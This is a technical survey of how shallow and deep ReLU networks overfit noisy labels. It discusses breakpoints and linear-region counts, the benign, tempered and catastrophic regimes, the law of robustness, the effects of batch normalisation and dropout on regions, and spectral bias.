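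Hanin, like Savarese and colleagues, left the thresholds out of the cost. Boursier and Flammarion included them, which multiplies the cost of a bend at x by √(1 + x²) and makes the smallest-weight fit unique. For n examples, this fit has at most n − 1 breakpoints. It has the fewest possible unless the line joining the examples curves the same way through six or more consecutive examples. Without the penalty on thresholds, some minimum-cost functions have infinitely many breakpoints.

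They also trained networks with 200 hidden neurons on a small data set. When the penalty included the thresholds, the function had two breakpoints, the fewest that could fit the data, because the active neurons had lined up with one another. The breakpoints were scattered when the penalty left the thresholds out, and parts of the function looked almost smooth.

Fewer breakpoints can make the predictions worse. For instance, joining the training points (0.9, 0), (1, 1), (2, 1) and (2.1, 0) with straight lines gives slopes of 10, 0 and −10, so the function has two breakpoints. A function with only one breakpoint has to extend the two steep lines until they meet at x = 1.5, at a height of 6. Both functions have a total change of slope of 20. If the measure of weight size includes the thresholds, it is slightly smaller for the function with one breakpoint (36.1 against 36.5), so minimizing it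 produces the spike. If the true value is zero, the spike raises the mean absolute error between x = 1 and x = 2 from 1 to 3.5, and the mean squared error from 1 to 14.3.

### Benign, tempered and catastrophic overfitting

Whether such spikes matter depends on how their total effect changes as the data grow. *Benign, Tempered, or Catastrophic* (Mallinar, Simon and colleagues, 2022) classifies learning methods by their expected test error as the number of examples goes to infinity.

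| Kind | Real-valued targets | K equally common classes |
|---|---|---|
| Benign | falls to the unavoidable error | falls to the unavoidable error |
| Tempered | settles at a finite higher value | settles between the unavoidable error and guessing |
| Catastrophic | grows without limit | reaches 1 − 1/K, the same as guessing |

The line joining the data points is tempered, since its excess error stays at (2/3)s². This holds even when the points are unevenly spaced, because the average excess error over a gap does not depend on the gap's length.

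Joshi, Vardi and Srebro (2023), in *Noisy Interpolation Learning with Shallow Univariate ReLU Networks*, analysed the smallest-weight fit with the thresholds included. Their inputs are random and uniform between 0 and 1, the true function has a bounded slope, and the network has one hidden layer of unlimited width and a free linear term. They found that when error is measured as the average of |output − target| to the power p, overfitting is tempered for p below 2 and catastrophic for p of 2 or more. Mean absolute error (p = 1) therefore stays bounded, but mean squared error (p = 2) does not.

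The cause is the uneven spacing of random inputs. As in the four-point example, a spike's height is roughly the length of the gap beneath it divided by the longer of the two gaps beside it. A very tall spike therefore needs a very short gap on each side. If u is a small fraction of the average gap, the chance that both gaps are shorter than u is proportional to u², so the chance of a spike taller than H is proportional to 1/H². The average of the height raised to the power p is therefore finite only if p is below 2. At p = 2, the same reasoning suggests that the error grows only like the logarithm of the sample size, so it might not look catastrophic in an experiment.

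The fit with fewer linear regions fails here. On the same random inputs, the line connecting the data points usually has more breakpoints, but its squared error stays bounded.

Joshi and colleagues also found that if the inputs lie on an even grid, a spike can at most double the height, and overfitting is tempered for every p. With random inputs, they found that the average error over all possible training sets is infinite even for p = 1, because the first two examples are occasionally so close together that the line through them is enormously wrong by the edge of the interval. Under Mallinar and colleagues' definition, which uses that average, the method would be catastrophic even though the absolute error on a typical training set is moderate.

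### Classification on a line

The height of a spike matters much less when only the sign of the output counts. In *From Tempered to Benign Overfitting in ReLU Neural Networks*, Kornowski, Yehudai and Shamir (2023) studied networks with one hidden layer on a task where the true label is always +1 and each training label flips to −1 with probability p. They measured error against the true labels, so a perfect classifier would score zero.

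They assumed that training had reached a local minimum of the weights' size among networks whose output on every training example has the same sign as its training label and a magnitude of at least 1. For networks with one input, they proved that the error is then proportional to p, the fraction of training examples with flipped labels. When a flipped example lies between two correct ones, the output is −1 at the flipped example and +1 at each neighbor. It is linear in between, so it crosses zero halfway. The network therefore mislabels new inputs in half of the gap on each side, and the two halves together make up about one average gap. If flips are rare, roughly a fraction p of new inputs get the wrong label, which is the same error as copying the label of the nearest training example.

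Under the weaker assumption that training reaches any stationary point of this problem, Kornowski and colleagues could show only that the error lies between constant multiples of p⁵ and √p. Neither result depends on the number of neurons, provided there are enough to fit the data.

### Why more inputs can confine the harm

With one input dimension, every noisy example has close neighbours, so fitting it affects the predictions for those neighbours. In high dimensions, random examples are far apart. Two random directions in 10,000 dimensions are almost perpendicular, with a typical cosine of 0.01.

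An idealised case has 1,000 examples at mutually perpendicular points, all at distance 1 from the origin of a 10,000-dimensional space. Their targets are random values of +1 or −1, and the true value is zero everywhere. A single linear function can fit all the examples. So can a network that gives each example its own neuron, with an output weight of +2 or −2. For inputs at distance 1 from the origin, each neuron switches on only when the cosine between the input and its example is above one half.

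| | One linear function | One neuron per example |
|---|---|---|
| Adjustable numbers | about 10,000 | about 10 million |
| Regions within distance 1 of the origin | 1 | about 167 million |
| Steepest slope | 32 | 3.5 |
| Mean squared error at random new points | 0.1 | practically 0 |

The new points are also at distance 1 from the origin, and almost none of them switch on a neuron, so the second function is nearly always exactly right. The linear function responds slightly to every example at every point, and these responses add up. The second function has so many regions because up to three neurons can be on at once, and each group of up to three gives a separate region. In this case, the function with millions of regions is both gentler and more accurate than the one with a single region. However, its weights were chosen by hand, and training may not find them.

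Kornowski and colleagues proved that training can reach a similarly harmless result. For inputs spread evenly over a sphere, overfitting is benign if a small enough share of the labels is flipped, the number of dimensions is at least on the order of the square of the number of examples, up to logarithmic factors, and training comes close enough to the smallest possible weights. In their proof, the thresholds give the network a positive output almost everywhere. The weights that fit the flipped examples are nearly perpendicular to new inputs, so these weights rarely overturn the correct answer.

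This argument depends on the thresholds. Without them, the boundary of every hidden neuron passes through the origin, and a small network cannot confine the effect of a flipped example to a small part of the sphere. Kornowski and colleagues proved that a two-neuron network without thresholds is wrong on at least half of all inputs if it fits even one flipped label. With n neurons, the error is at least 1/2ⁿ.

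In their experiments, the change from tempered to benign overfitting was gradual. They trained networks of 1,000 hidden neurons on 500 or 2,000 examples, and the error fell as the input dimension grew relative to the number of examples. This happened well outside the range that the theorems cover. When nearly half of the labels were flipped, the error stayed clearly above zero even at the highest input dimension they tried. Changing the width from 50 to 3,000 neurons made almost no difference.

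Mallinar and colleagues found a similar effect of dimension in kernel regression, which predicts by comparing a new input with every training example. Extremely wide networks behave like kernel regression when their weights barely move during training. For the kernels that correspond to ReLU networks, the paper's formula gives an excess error proportional to s²/d, where d is the input dimension, so overfitting is tempered in any fixed dimension but gets milder as d grows. The formula relies on an approximation that can fail when d is small. For the closely related Laplace kernel in one dimension, the formula gives an excess of s², but the kernel's predictions approach the joined-up line, whose excess is (2/3)s².

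### Signal strength and one linear region

High dimension is not enough if the examples contain little information about the true label. In *Training shallow ReLU networks on noisy data using hinge loss*, George, Murray and colleagues (2023) studied examples that combine a signal with random input noise. The signal points in one direction for one class and in the opposite direction for the other, while the noise vectors of different examples are nearly perpendicular. A number γ between 0 and 1 sets the strength of the signal. Some labels are flipped, and training stops correcting an example once the network's output on it passes a fixed margin.

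For a training set with about n examples, they describe three outcomes:

- **Strong signal.** If nγ is much larger than 1, the combined pull of the correct examples outweighs that of each flipped one. The network never fits the flipped labels, and it predicts well.
- **Moderate signal.** The network learns the shared direction and also fits each flipped example through its individual noise. Overfitting is benign.
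- **Very weak signal.** The network fits everything through the individual noise and predicts badly.

Their theorem for the benign case needs γ to be below order 1/n but above order 1/√d, ignoring logarithmic factors. This requires d to be at least of order n², so 1,000 examples would need about a million input dimensions. Karhadkar, George and colleagues (2024) reduced this requirement to d of order n in *Benign Overfitting in Leaky ReLU Networks with Moderate Input Dimension*. They used leaky ReLU neurons, which multiply negative sums by a number α between 0 and 1 instead of replacing them with zero. They proved that overfitting is benign if γ is at least of order 1/k, where k is the number of flipped labels. If γ is at most of order 1/d, the network is wrong on at least one-eighth of new examples.

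Karhadkar and colleagues allow α to equal 1. A leaky neuron with α = 1 passes its sum on unchanged, so the whole network computes one linear function and has exactly one region. Their conditions for benign and harmful overfitting still apply, so a network with a single region can fit noisy labels harmlessly or harmfully, depending on the strength of the signal. A linear function can fit any labels on the training examples here because there are enough input dimensions, so we can infer little from this result about problems with far more examples than input dimensions.

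### The law of robustness

The theorems on overfitting concern test error. Bubeck and Sellke (2021), in *A Universal Law of Robustness via Isoperimetry*, proved a general result about slopes. Suppose a model with p parameters fits n noisy examples with d inputs each, and its mean squared training error is below the noise variance σ² by at least ε. Then, with high probability, its steepest slope is at least of order

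(ε/σ) × √(nd/p)

apart from logarithmic factors. About n parameters are usually enough to fit n examples, but keeping the steepest slope bounded takes about nd. The main assumptions are:

- The targets contain real noise, so σ² is above zero.
- Small changes to the parameters make limited changes to the function, and no parameter is larger than some fixed power of n and d.
- The inputs satisfy isoperimetry, or come from a mixture of not too many sources that do. Isoperimetry means that a function with slope at most L is nearly constant over most of the data. The chance that it differs from its mean by more than t is at most 2 exp(−dt²/(2cL²)), for some constant c.
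- The number of inputs is large enough relative to L²σ²/ε².

The proof is simplest for random labels of +1 and −1. By isoperimetry, a fixed function with slope at most L is almost always close to its mean, so it cannot often be near +1 and also often near −1. The chance that it fits all n labels is at most about exp(−nd/L²). A model with p parameters can produce roughly eᵖ noticeably different functions, ignoring logarithms. For one of them to fit, p must be at least about nd/L², so L must be at least about √(nd/p).

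The two functions that fitted 1,000 perpendicular examples match this trade-off. For about 10,000 parameters, the formula gives a slope of about 32, the same as the linear function's. For about 10 million, it gives about 1, while the function with one neuron per example has a slope of 3.5. The extra parameters allowed a gentler slope, and the function that used them has far more linear regions.

The law is a lower bound on the function's steepest slope. Bubeck and Sellke point out that the average squared slope of an interpolating function can still be exponentially small, so measuring slopes at typical inputs does not test the law directly. The law also does not limit test error or determine how many regions the function has.

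Isoperimetry is the hardest assumption to check for real data. According to *The Price of Robustness* (2026), isoperimetry improves on a standard probability bound only for functions whose slope is below √(d/c). Bubeck and Sellke suggest replacing d with a smaller effective dimension for images, and estimate that a smooth fit to the 60,000 MNIST digits would need 1 to 10 million parameters. Earlier experiments had produced robust digit classifiers with roughly 200,000 to 3 million parameters. Bubeck and Sellke call the comparison highly speculative.

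### How little the theory covers depth

Nearly all of these theorems are about networks with one hidden layer. These include the results on smallest weights and breakpoints, Joshi and colleagues' result on spikes, and all three sets of theorems on classification. The proofs rely on features that deeper networks lack. With one input and one hidden layer, for example, each neuron has one breakpoint, and the weight penalty for that breakpoint is the size of its bend. In a deeper network, one neuron can create many breakpoints, and changing an early weight moves all of them.

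The law of robustness also covers deep networks. With D layers, the lower bound becomes √(nd/(Dp)), which falls as D grows. But Bubeck and Sellke show that the dependence on D almost disappears if the product of the layers' largest stretching factors stays within a fixed power of n and d. They do not know of a deep network that gains from the weaker bound, and they leave the role of depth open. Their limit on the size of the parameters is also necessary once a network has two hidden layers. *A law of robustness for two-layer neural networks with arbitrary weights* (2026) studies networks with one hidden layer, for which Bubeck and Sellke had left open whether the limit is needed.

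The kernel results of Mallinar and colleagues apply to deep ReLU networks only when the networks are extremely wide and their weights barely move. In such networks, depth does not change how the excess error shrinks with the number of inputs. For ordinary deep networks, they reported experiments but no theorems. When they trained image classifiers until the classifiers fitted flipped labels, the error levelled off above the optimum as the data grew, which is tempered overfitting. When they stopped training early, the networks came close to benign behaviour.

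*Provable Tempered Overfitting of Minimal Nets and Typical Nets* (2024) proves tempered overfitting for deep networks whose weights can take only two values, both for the smallest network that fits the data and for a randomly chosen one that fits. *Sufficient Conditions for Stability of Minimum-Norm Interpolating Deep ReLU Networks* (2026) gives conditions under which deep networks that fit the data with the smallest possible weights are stable, meaning that a small change to the training set has little effect on them. Neither result shows where a deep network's linear regions lie when it fits noise. Other recent work still concerns networks with one hidden layer. For example, *Benign Overfitting of Two-Layer ReLU Networks in Fixed Dimension through Localized Initialization* (2025) looks for benign overfitting when the input dimension is fixed.

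In their one direct comparison of depths, Kornowski and colleagues repeated their experiment on 500 examples with two hidden layers instead of one, and the results looked much the same. They still concluded that the role of depth "remains unclear".

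## Exact region counts in small networks trained on random labels

Where theorems about depth are lacking, a program can count the regions of a small deep network. When researchers trained such networks on random labels, the number of regions usually rose, but only by a small factor. The counts are weaker evidence about where the regions were located than about how many there were.

### Counting regions one neuron at a time

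Hanin and Rolnick start with the whole input area as one region and add the network's neurons from the first layer to the last. No earlier neuron switches on or off inside an existing region, so the new neuron's weighted sum is a linear function of the input there. A linear function takes its largest and smallest values at the corners of a region, so the program only has to check the corners. The new neuron splits the region in two only if its sum is above the threshold at some corners and below it at others.

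The network with the bent boundary gives a short example. Take the square in which both inputs run from −2 to 2.

1. The neuron max(0, x₁) switches at x₁ = 0. Two corners of the square lie on each side, so the square splits into two rectangles.
2. The neuron max(0, x₂) splits both rectangles, which makes four smaller squares.
3. The second-layer neuron switches on when the first two outputs add up to more than 1. At the corners of the upper right square they add up to 0, 2, 2 and 4, so the neuron splits it. In the upper left and lower right squares the total is 0 at two corners and 2 at the other two, so the neuron splits those as well. In the lower left square the total is 0 at every corner, and the square stays whole.

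The method gives the same seven activation regions found earlier. It finds every region, including tiny ones that a program testing only sample points could miss.

Counting is quick along a line, where each region is an interval with two ends, but in more dimensions there are too many regions. For 96 neurons with random weights, the estimate neurons^d/d!, where d is the number of dimensions, gives 96 regions on a line, 4,608 in a plane, about 147,000 in three dimensions and about 18 trillion in ten. The number of corners also grows, and a box in 784 dimensions has 2⁷⁸⁴. *AffineLens* (Wei, Qi and colleagues, 2026) avoids listing corners by describing each region with inequalities. It uses linear programming, which optimises a linear quantity under linear constraints, to find which boundaries cut a region, and then steps across each face to the next region. The work still grows exponentially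 with the number of dimensions. In the worst case, a region in d dimensions cut by m boundaries needs on the order of m(m + 1)^d linear programs.

Exact studies therefore keep to lines, planes and networks with two or three inputs.

### Handwritten digits with correct labels

Hanin and Rolnick first counted regions in networks that learned the correct MNIST labels. The networks varied in depth and width and were fully connected, meaning that every neuron receives every output of the previous layer. After 20 epochs (passes through the training data), they reached 95–98% test accuracy. In each of six runs, Hanin and Rolnick counted the regions along 100 lines, each through the origin and a random training image.

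Before training, a line crossed about as many regions as the network had neurons, regardless of how the neurons were arranged in layers. The number fell slightly early in training, then recovered, and always stayed within a small factor of its starting value. In their other paper, Hanin and Rolnick saw the same dip and recovery in the number of regions on planes through the origin and two training images. Those counts started near half the square of the number of neurons, as the average-case theory predicts.

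The distance to the nearest boundary also depended mainly on the number of neurons. Hanin and Rolnick measured it at 10,000 random inputs whose pixels matched MNIST in mean and variance, and averaged the results over 12 runs. Throughout training, the average distance stayed between about 0.4/n and 1.5/n, where n is the number of neurons. For 96 neurons, that is between about 0.004 and 0.016. In a network with four layers of 16 neurons, the distribution of distances shifted only slightly towards larger values over 20 epochs.

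### Handwritten digits with random labels

To test memorisation, Hanin and Rolnick replaced different shares of the MNIST labels with random ones. They trained a network with three hidden layers of 32 neurons and averaged the region counts over 100 lines and 40 training runs. The theory predicted about 96 regions per line.

Networks that had to memorise more random labels ended up with slightly more regions. The count always stayed within a small constant factor of its starting value. This architecture can produce at most 33³ = 35,937 regions along a line, so the networks trained on noise used very little of the capacity that depth provides.

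### Random points in the plane

A network with two inputs has much less freedom to fit labels within a single region, so it should need more regions to fit noise. Hanin and Rolnick trained the same architecture for 2,000 epochs to memorise random points in the plane with random binary labels, again in 40 runs. With two inputs, the algorithm can count every region, and the predicted count was 96²/2 = 4,608.

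The count rose during training, and it rose more when the network memorised more points. The exception was the hardest task, which the network essentially failed to learn. Hanin and Rolnick suggest that the network may have lacked capacity. It had only about 2,200 weights and thresholds, but it had plenty of possible regions, since some weight settings give this architecture more than 34 million.

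Qi, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Expressivity Saturation*, more directly measured the gap between how many regions a network can have and how many it can learn. They trained networks with one input and three equal hidden layers to copy functions with a known number of linear pieces, and required an error of at most 0.02 everywhere. The smallest network that succeeded from all three random starts had 108 neurons for a function with four pieces and 144 for one with sixteen. No network with up to 192 neurons succeeded with 24 pieces, although the largest could in principle produce 65³ = 274,625. The strict error limit may account for part of this gap.

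Hanin and Rolnick also checked whether their training settings had kept the counts low. Using 5,000 random points, they varied the learning rate, which sets the size of the training steps. Learning failed at a rate of 0.01. The rate they used in all their other experiments, 0.001, gave the most regions, but still only a small multiple of the number before training.

Hanin and Rolnick then varied the size of the starting weights. Multiplying every weight by c has the same effect on the regions as dividing the thresholds in layer k by c^k. For example, doubling the weights of a three-layer network is like dividing the thresholds in its successive layers by 2, 4 and 8. Dividing all the thresholds by the same factor would not change the total number of regions, so they expected these unequal factors to have little effect, and the counts matched this expectation. Among networks with the same training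 accuracy, those with larger starting weights had more regions, but a badly chosen scale made high accuracy harder to reach.

### What these counts can miss

The tiny starting thresholds in these experiments affect what the counts mean. If every threshold were exactly zero, doubling an input would double every neuron's sum, so the same neurons would stay on. Every region would be a wedge or cone with its tip at the origin, and a line through the origin could pass from one region to another only at the origin.

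With tiny thresholds, the line crosses about 96 regions, but nearly all of them are very close to the origin. The formula of Kogan and colleagues, rescaled for 784 inputs, puts half of the third layer's breakpoints within about 0.03 of the origin before training. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, a typical digit is about 9 from the origin. Boundaries also pass close to the digits, but most run alongside the line there and do not cross it.

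As training changes the thresholds, breakpoints can spread out towards the images, so the number close to an image can rise a great deal while the total stays near 96. The same applies in the plane. By a rough estimate, most of the 4,608 starting regions lie within about 0.01 of the origin, and the rest of the plane contains only around 200 wedges. If the training points were spread over a distance of about 1, the number of regions among them probably rose far more than the total did.

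Counting regions along lines can also miss crowding around a mislabelled image, just as sampling random inputs can. If the network encloses one such image in a small pocket, the pocket adds only two regions to the about 96 on a line through that image, and a line through any other image will almost never cross it. Hanin and Rolnick averaged over all their lines and did not report results separately for those through mislabelled images, so an effect of this size would be hard to see.

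Their networks were also small and fully connected. They believed that similar results hold for convolutional networks, which apply the same small filters across a whole image, but had not checked the technical details.

### Counts in a square around the data

Qi and colleagues counted only the regions inside the square that contained their training points. They used the same three layers of 32 neurons, gave every point a random label and trained for up to 50,000 epochs. These are their average counts over five runs:

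| Training points | Start | 10 epochs | 100 epochs | 1,000 epochs | 10,000 epochs | 50,000 epochs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 1,151 | 938 | 1,219 | 1,784 | 1,950 | 2,436 |
| 500 | 1,151 | 949 | 1,511 | 2,730 | 3,929 | 4,229 |
| 1,000 | 1,153 | 1,030 | 1,288 | 2,233 | 2,774 | 3,152 |
| 2,000 | 1,154 | 824 | 1,457 | 1,360 | 1,502 | 1,925 |
| 5,000 | 1,151 | 796 | 289 | 97 | 452 | 621 |
| 10,000 | 1,152 | 838 | 41 | 44 | 68 | 41 |

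With up to 2,000 points, the count dipped and then rose, as it did on MNIST, but it ended well above its starting value. The largest rise was nearly fourfold. This is compatible with Hanin and Rolnick's smaller increases, because the square started with only about a quarter of the regions that the theory predicts for the whole plane, and some of the added regions may have come from boundaries that moved into the square.

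With 10,000 points, almost no regions remained. The network also failed to fit the noise and formed no useful boundary between the classes, so the low count is not evidence about overfitting. The extra training steps per epoch that larger data sets require do not explain the difference in counts. Training for 5,000 epochs on 200 points produced 2,139 regions, and training for 100 epochs on 10,000 points produced 41, although both runs took between 31,000 and 35,000 steps.

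The result for 5,000 points may depend on the training method. After 10,000 epochs, Adam, the usual method, left 452 regions, while plain stochastic gradient descent left 962. Qi and colleagues count both as a collapse, although 962 is not far below the starting count. Hanin and Rolnick had trained the same hidden layers on 5,000 random points without reporting any such fall at their standard learning rate.

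Three-dimensional inputs gave a similar pattern. A network with three layers of 16 neurons started with 868 regions in a cube around the data. After 100 epochs, it had 1,281 regions when trained on 10,000 random labels and 608 when trained on 100,000.

Learnable labels can add regions as well. Qi and colleagues trained the network with layers of 32 on three sets of 1,000 points and counted its regions after 100 epochs. It had 1,725 regions when the points formed two interlocking half-moons, 2,505 when they formed rings in five classes, and 1,288 when the labels were random. This comparison doesn't isolate the effect of noise, because the points were in different places and random labels take longer to learn, but it does mean that a rising count is not by itself a sign of memorisation.

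The starting counts typically differ by only one or two regions between runs, which is suspiciously little for independent random starts of a three-layer network. The runs may have shared their starting weights, in which case the reported spreads understate the uncertainty.

### Batch normalisation and dropout

Batch normalisation and dropout, two common training techniques, change the regions even when the labels are correct. Batch normalisation takes each neuron's sum, subtracts its average over the current batch of examples, divides by its standard deviation, and then applies a learned scale and shift. Dropout switches off randomly chosen neurons during training.

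Zhang and Wu (2020), in *Empirical Studies on the Properties of Linear Regions in Deep Neural Networks*, examined MNIST networks with three layers of 1,024 neurons. These networks are too large for a full count of their regions, but finding the region around a single image is easy. It is defined by 3,072 inequalities, one per neuron, and another 1,568 that limit the 784 pixel values. They measured the region's size by the largest ball that fits inside it.

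Batch normalisation gave the smallest balls. Dropout mainly narrowed the regions where the predicted digit changes, which were usually narrower than the regions around test images anyway. So where the small regions were depended on the training technique, even without label noise.

A narrow region can still extend a long way. For each of 1,000 test images, Zhang and Wu searched the region around the image for the point where the network was most confident in each digit. They then measured the distance from the image to the farthest of these points and counted how many different digits the network predicted at them.

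| Training | Learning rate | Test accuracy | Farthest point | Digits predicted in one region |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 0.001 | 97.8% | 26.4 | 1.1 |
| Batch normalisation | 0.001 | 97.9% | 14.9 | 1.1 |
| Dropout | 0.001 | 97.5% | 25.3 | 1.0 |
| Plain | 0.0001 | 98.0% | 23.8 | 8.8 |
| Batch normalisation | 0.0001 | 98.3% | 7.6 | 2.6 |
| Dropout | 0.0001 | 98.2% | 25.4 | 1.0 |

The network whose regions extended the least had the highest test accuracy. The accuracies are too close for this to mean much, but they count against any simple rule that small regions go with bad predictions. In the plain network with the lower learning rate, a single linear region contained inputs that the network classified as almost nine different digits. The prediction can therefore change without the input crossing a region boundary, whereas Hanin and Rolnick had suggested that two inputs in the same region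 were unlikely to be classified differently.

Zhang and Wu found that batch normalisation had a weaker effect in convolutional networks trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs, where it reduced the average distance to the farthest point from 27.1 to 20.9. They stopped training early to limit overfitting, so their results do not show how either technique changes the regions of a network that memorises noise.

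*Training-Time Batch Normalization Reshapes Local Partition Geometry in Piecewise-Affine Networks* (Qi, Wei and colleagues, 2026) includes exact region counts in two dimensions. One comparison shows that the total number of regions can reveal little about where they lie. In a network with two inputs and one hidden layer of 128 neurons, each neuron switches along a straight line. Unless some lines are parallel or three meet at a point, the 128 lines divide the plane into 8,257 regions. After training on 200 points from five classes, the network had 2,238 regions in a window around the centre of the data without batch normalisation and 6,552 with it.

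The number of regions in the window is 1, plus the number of lines that cut it, plus the number of places where two lines cross inside it. At most 128 of the 4,314 extra regions can come from additional lines, so nearly all come from crossings. Batch normalisation makes crossings more likely because it positions each neuron's boundary relative to the batch average. The learned shifts start at zero, so every first-layer boundary initially passes through that average. Small shifts then move the lines slightly away from it, but most pairs still cross close to the data.

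In deeper networks, batch normalisation raised the local count by more. With three layers of 128 neurons, the window contained 29,351 regions after training without batch normalisation and 161,100 with it. The average-case estimate for the whole plane, half the square of the number of neurons, is 73,728, so with batch normalisation the window alone contained more than twice that many. Hanin and Rolnick found that counts stay close to this estimate in plain networks, but their finding may not carry over to networks with batch normalisation.

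### Depth and label noise together

Hanin and Rolnick compared architectures on correct labels but varied the label noise in only one architecture. In *Expressivity Saturation*, Qi and colleagues varied the number of random points and the layer width, but every network they trained on random labels had three hidden layers, and all of the labels were random. No exact-count study from 2025 or 2026 appears to vary depth and the share of false labels together.

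With two inputs and one hidden layer, 96 neurons can make at most 4,657 regions. Random starting weights almost always reach that maximum, so training on noise can then move or remove regions but cannot increase the total. The increases that Hanin and Rolnick saw across the whole plane therefore required more than one hidden layer. Nobody has measured whether the increase would be larger with the 96 neurons arranged in six layers of 16 instead of three layers of 32.

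## Where regions gather when the target oscillates rapidly

A network can need many small regions even when every label is correct. Linear pieces follow a curve closely only if they are short where it bends, so real but rapid variation in the target can crowd regions together, an effect people often attribute to noise.

### Short pieces where the target curves

Join two points on a smooth curve f with a straight line, and let h be the distance between them along the input axis. If the second derivative f″ is constant, the gap between the curve and the line is a parabola. It is zero at both ends and reaches h²|f″|/8 halfway along. If f″ varies, the gap stays within the parabola for the largest value of |f″| on that piece, so

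error ≤ h² × (largest |f″| on the piece) / 8

Halving a piece's length therefore cuts this bound to a quarter. To keep the error below ε, a piece can be about √(8ε/|f″|) long, so the density of pieces in an efficient approximation is proportional to √|f″|.

For a sine wave of height 1 that completes m cycles between x = 0 and x = 1, the largest |f″| is (2πm)². With ε = 0.01, the figures are:

| | 5 cycles | 50 cycles |
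|---|---|---|
| Largest second derivative | 987 | 98,696 |
| Shortest piece needed | 0.009 | 0.0009 |
| Pieces of equal length | 112 | 1,111 |
| Pieces fitted to the local curvature | about 85 | about 850 |

A wave with ten times the frequency needs ten times as many pieces. Height matters less, because the number of pieces grows only with the square root of the height. A ripple of height 0.1 with 50 cycles needs about 270 pieces, three times as many as the slow wave that is ten times taller.

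The short pieces belong at the crests and troughs, where the wave curves most sharply, because its steepest stretches are nearly straight. A network is therefore not necessarily steep where its regions are small. The calculation describes only good approximations, which training may not find.

### A target with one curved half

To illustrate this, Humayun and colleagues trained a two-input network to output sin(x₁) + cos(x₂) where x₁ was negative and zero elsewhere. In their plot of the trained network, the regions are much denser in the half where the target curves.

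This agrees with the approximation argument but only illustrates it. The experiment had no noise condition, so it can't show whether noise would attract boundaries in the same way. The target also jumps at x₁ = 0, from cos(x₂) just left of the line to zero just right of it, so the network needs closely spaced boundaries there whatever the curvature on either side. Since the right half is flat, the plot doesn't test whether density rises gradually with curvature.

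### Slow variation first

In *On the Spectral Bias of Neural Networks*, Rahaman, Baratin and colleagues (2018) found that ReLU networks tend to learn a target's slow variation before its fast variation, a tendency they called spectral bias. They explained this using Fourier analysis, which represents a function as a sum of waves of different frequencies.

With one input, the core of the argument takes three steps:

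1. The slope of a piecewise linear function changes only at its breakpoints, so its second derivative is zero everywhere else.
2. Differentiating a wave of frequency k twice multiplies its size by k² (with k in radians per unit).
3. The size of the function's component at frequency k is therefore at most its total change of slope divided by k².

In a network with one hidden layer, making the weights as small as possible also minimises the total change of slope. This total is about 628 for the 5-cycle wave and about 62,800 for the 50-cycle wave. It grows a hundredfold when the frequency grows tenfold, because there are ten times as many turns and the slope changes ten times as much at each one.

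For networks with d inputs, Rahaman and colleagues proved that the Fourier components shrink with frequency k like 1/k^(d+1) in almost every direction, but can shrink as slowly as 1/k² in directions perpendicular to a region boundary. The constant in front is at most the number of regions times the steepest slope, so strong fast variation needs many regions, steep slopes or both. Rahaman and colleagues emphasised slopes because steep slopes need large weights, and weights grow only gradually during training.

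Researchers trained a network with six layers of 256 neurons on a sum of ten sine waves with 5, 10, 15 and so on up to 50 cycles, sampled at 200 points. The network fitted the slow waves first, even when the fastest wave was ten times as tall as the slowest. The weights grew as the network learned the faster waves. In another experiment, small random changes to the trained weights degraded the fast waves much more than the slow ones.

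They also compared depth with width on a target that was zero except for a single spike at x = 0.5, much like one bad point among correct ones. A spike contains every frequency in equal strength. Adding layers of 16 neurons made the fit at high frequencies much better, while widening a three-layer network helped far less, even though the widths grew exponentially and the depths only linearly. Depth therefore made the spike easier to fit. But the experiment measured frequencies, not regions, and steeper slopes alone could explain the result, since the limit that the weights place on the slope grows exponentially with depth.

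### Later work on spectral bias

Work from 2025 and 2026 supports the general tendency but qualifies the explanation. *Neural Spectral Bias and Conformal Correlators I* (2026) reports that researchers have seen the tendency across many architectures, activation functions and data sets, but that its strength depends on the activation function and the creases in ReLU networks weaken it. *Spectral methods* (2026) notes that kernel-based theory explains the tendency only for some architectures and situations.

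*Mathematical analysis of one-layer neural network with fixed biases* (2026) gives an exact rate for a simple network with one input, one hidden layer and fixed breakpoints. For a given step size, the network learns frequencies up to roughly the fourth root of n after n training steps, so doubling the frequency takes about 16 times as many steps.

Zhai (2025), in *Is the Frequency Principle always valid?*, argued that learning low frequencies before high ones is a tendency rather than a rule, because some starting conditions and error patterns reverse the order. Part of the disagreement is about how to define learning speed. Zhai compared how quickly the error at each frequency falls in absolute terms, so a high-frequency component can lead because its error is much larger. Rahaman and colleagues divided each component by its target amplitude, which removes that advantage.

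### Noise at different frequencies

If networks learn fast variation late, they should also learn fast noise late. Rahaman and colleagues tested this on two classes of MNIST digits. They added a wave, β sin(k‖x‖), to the correct targets, where ‖x‖ is the image's distance from the origin, k sets the frequency and β the height. They then measured validation error, which compares the network's outputs on other images with the correct targets. Slow noise raised the lowest validation error, and raised it more when β was larger. With faster noise, the error fell early in training and then rose, and its lowest value hardly depended on β.

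Unlike random label errors, this noise was a smooth function of the image, so similar images received similar errors. At k = 0.5, one of the higher frequencies tested, a full cycle spans about 12.6 units of distance, more than the range most digits cover.

Another experiment used noise that varied more quickly between images. The network came close to the correct targets after about 200 steps. As it then learned the noise, its error on the correct targets grew while its training error kept falling.

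Random errors that are independent across examples contain all frequencies, and on evenly spaced examples their average strength is the same at each frequency. If a network learned exactly the slowest tenth of the frequency components, it would still fit about a tenth of the noise variance. Spectral bias can therefore delay fitting most random noise, but it can't separate noise from signal, because it would also delay fitting a real pattern that varies quickly.

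### Boundaries that stay and boundaries that move

A network can fit a rapidly varying target by moving its region boundaries or by changing the slopes on either side of them. *Gradient Dynamics of Shallow Univariate ReLU Networks* (Williams, Trager and colleagues, 2019) showed that, in a network with one input and one hidden layer, the starting weights largely determine which of these happens.

A neuron with input weight a, threshold b and output weight c adds c × max(0, ax − b) to the output. Its breakpoint is at b/a. Gradient descent changes a and b at a rate proportional to c, and changes c at a rate proportional to the neuron's output. When the steps are very small, c² − a² − b² stays constant. If a and b start much larger than c, the breakpoint barely moves and training mostly changes how sharply the function bends there. If c starts much larger than a and b, the breakpoint can move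 far.

Williams and colleagues proved that if a very wide network's breakpoints start out evenly spread and stay fixed during training, the network learns a cubic spline, a smooth curve through all the examples. The network is still piecewise linear, but its pieces are too short to see. For the five examples with one bad point at x = 1, the spline passes through the bad point and also dips to about −0.16 between the correct examples at x = −1 and x = 0, where the tent stays at zero.

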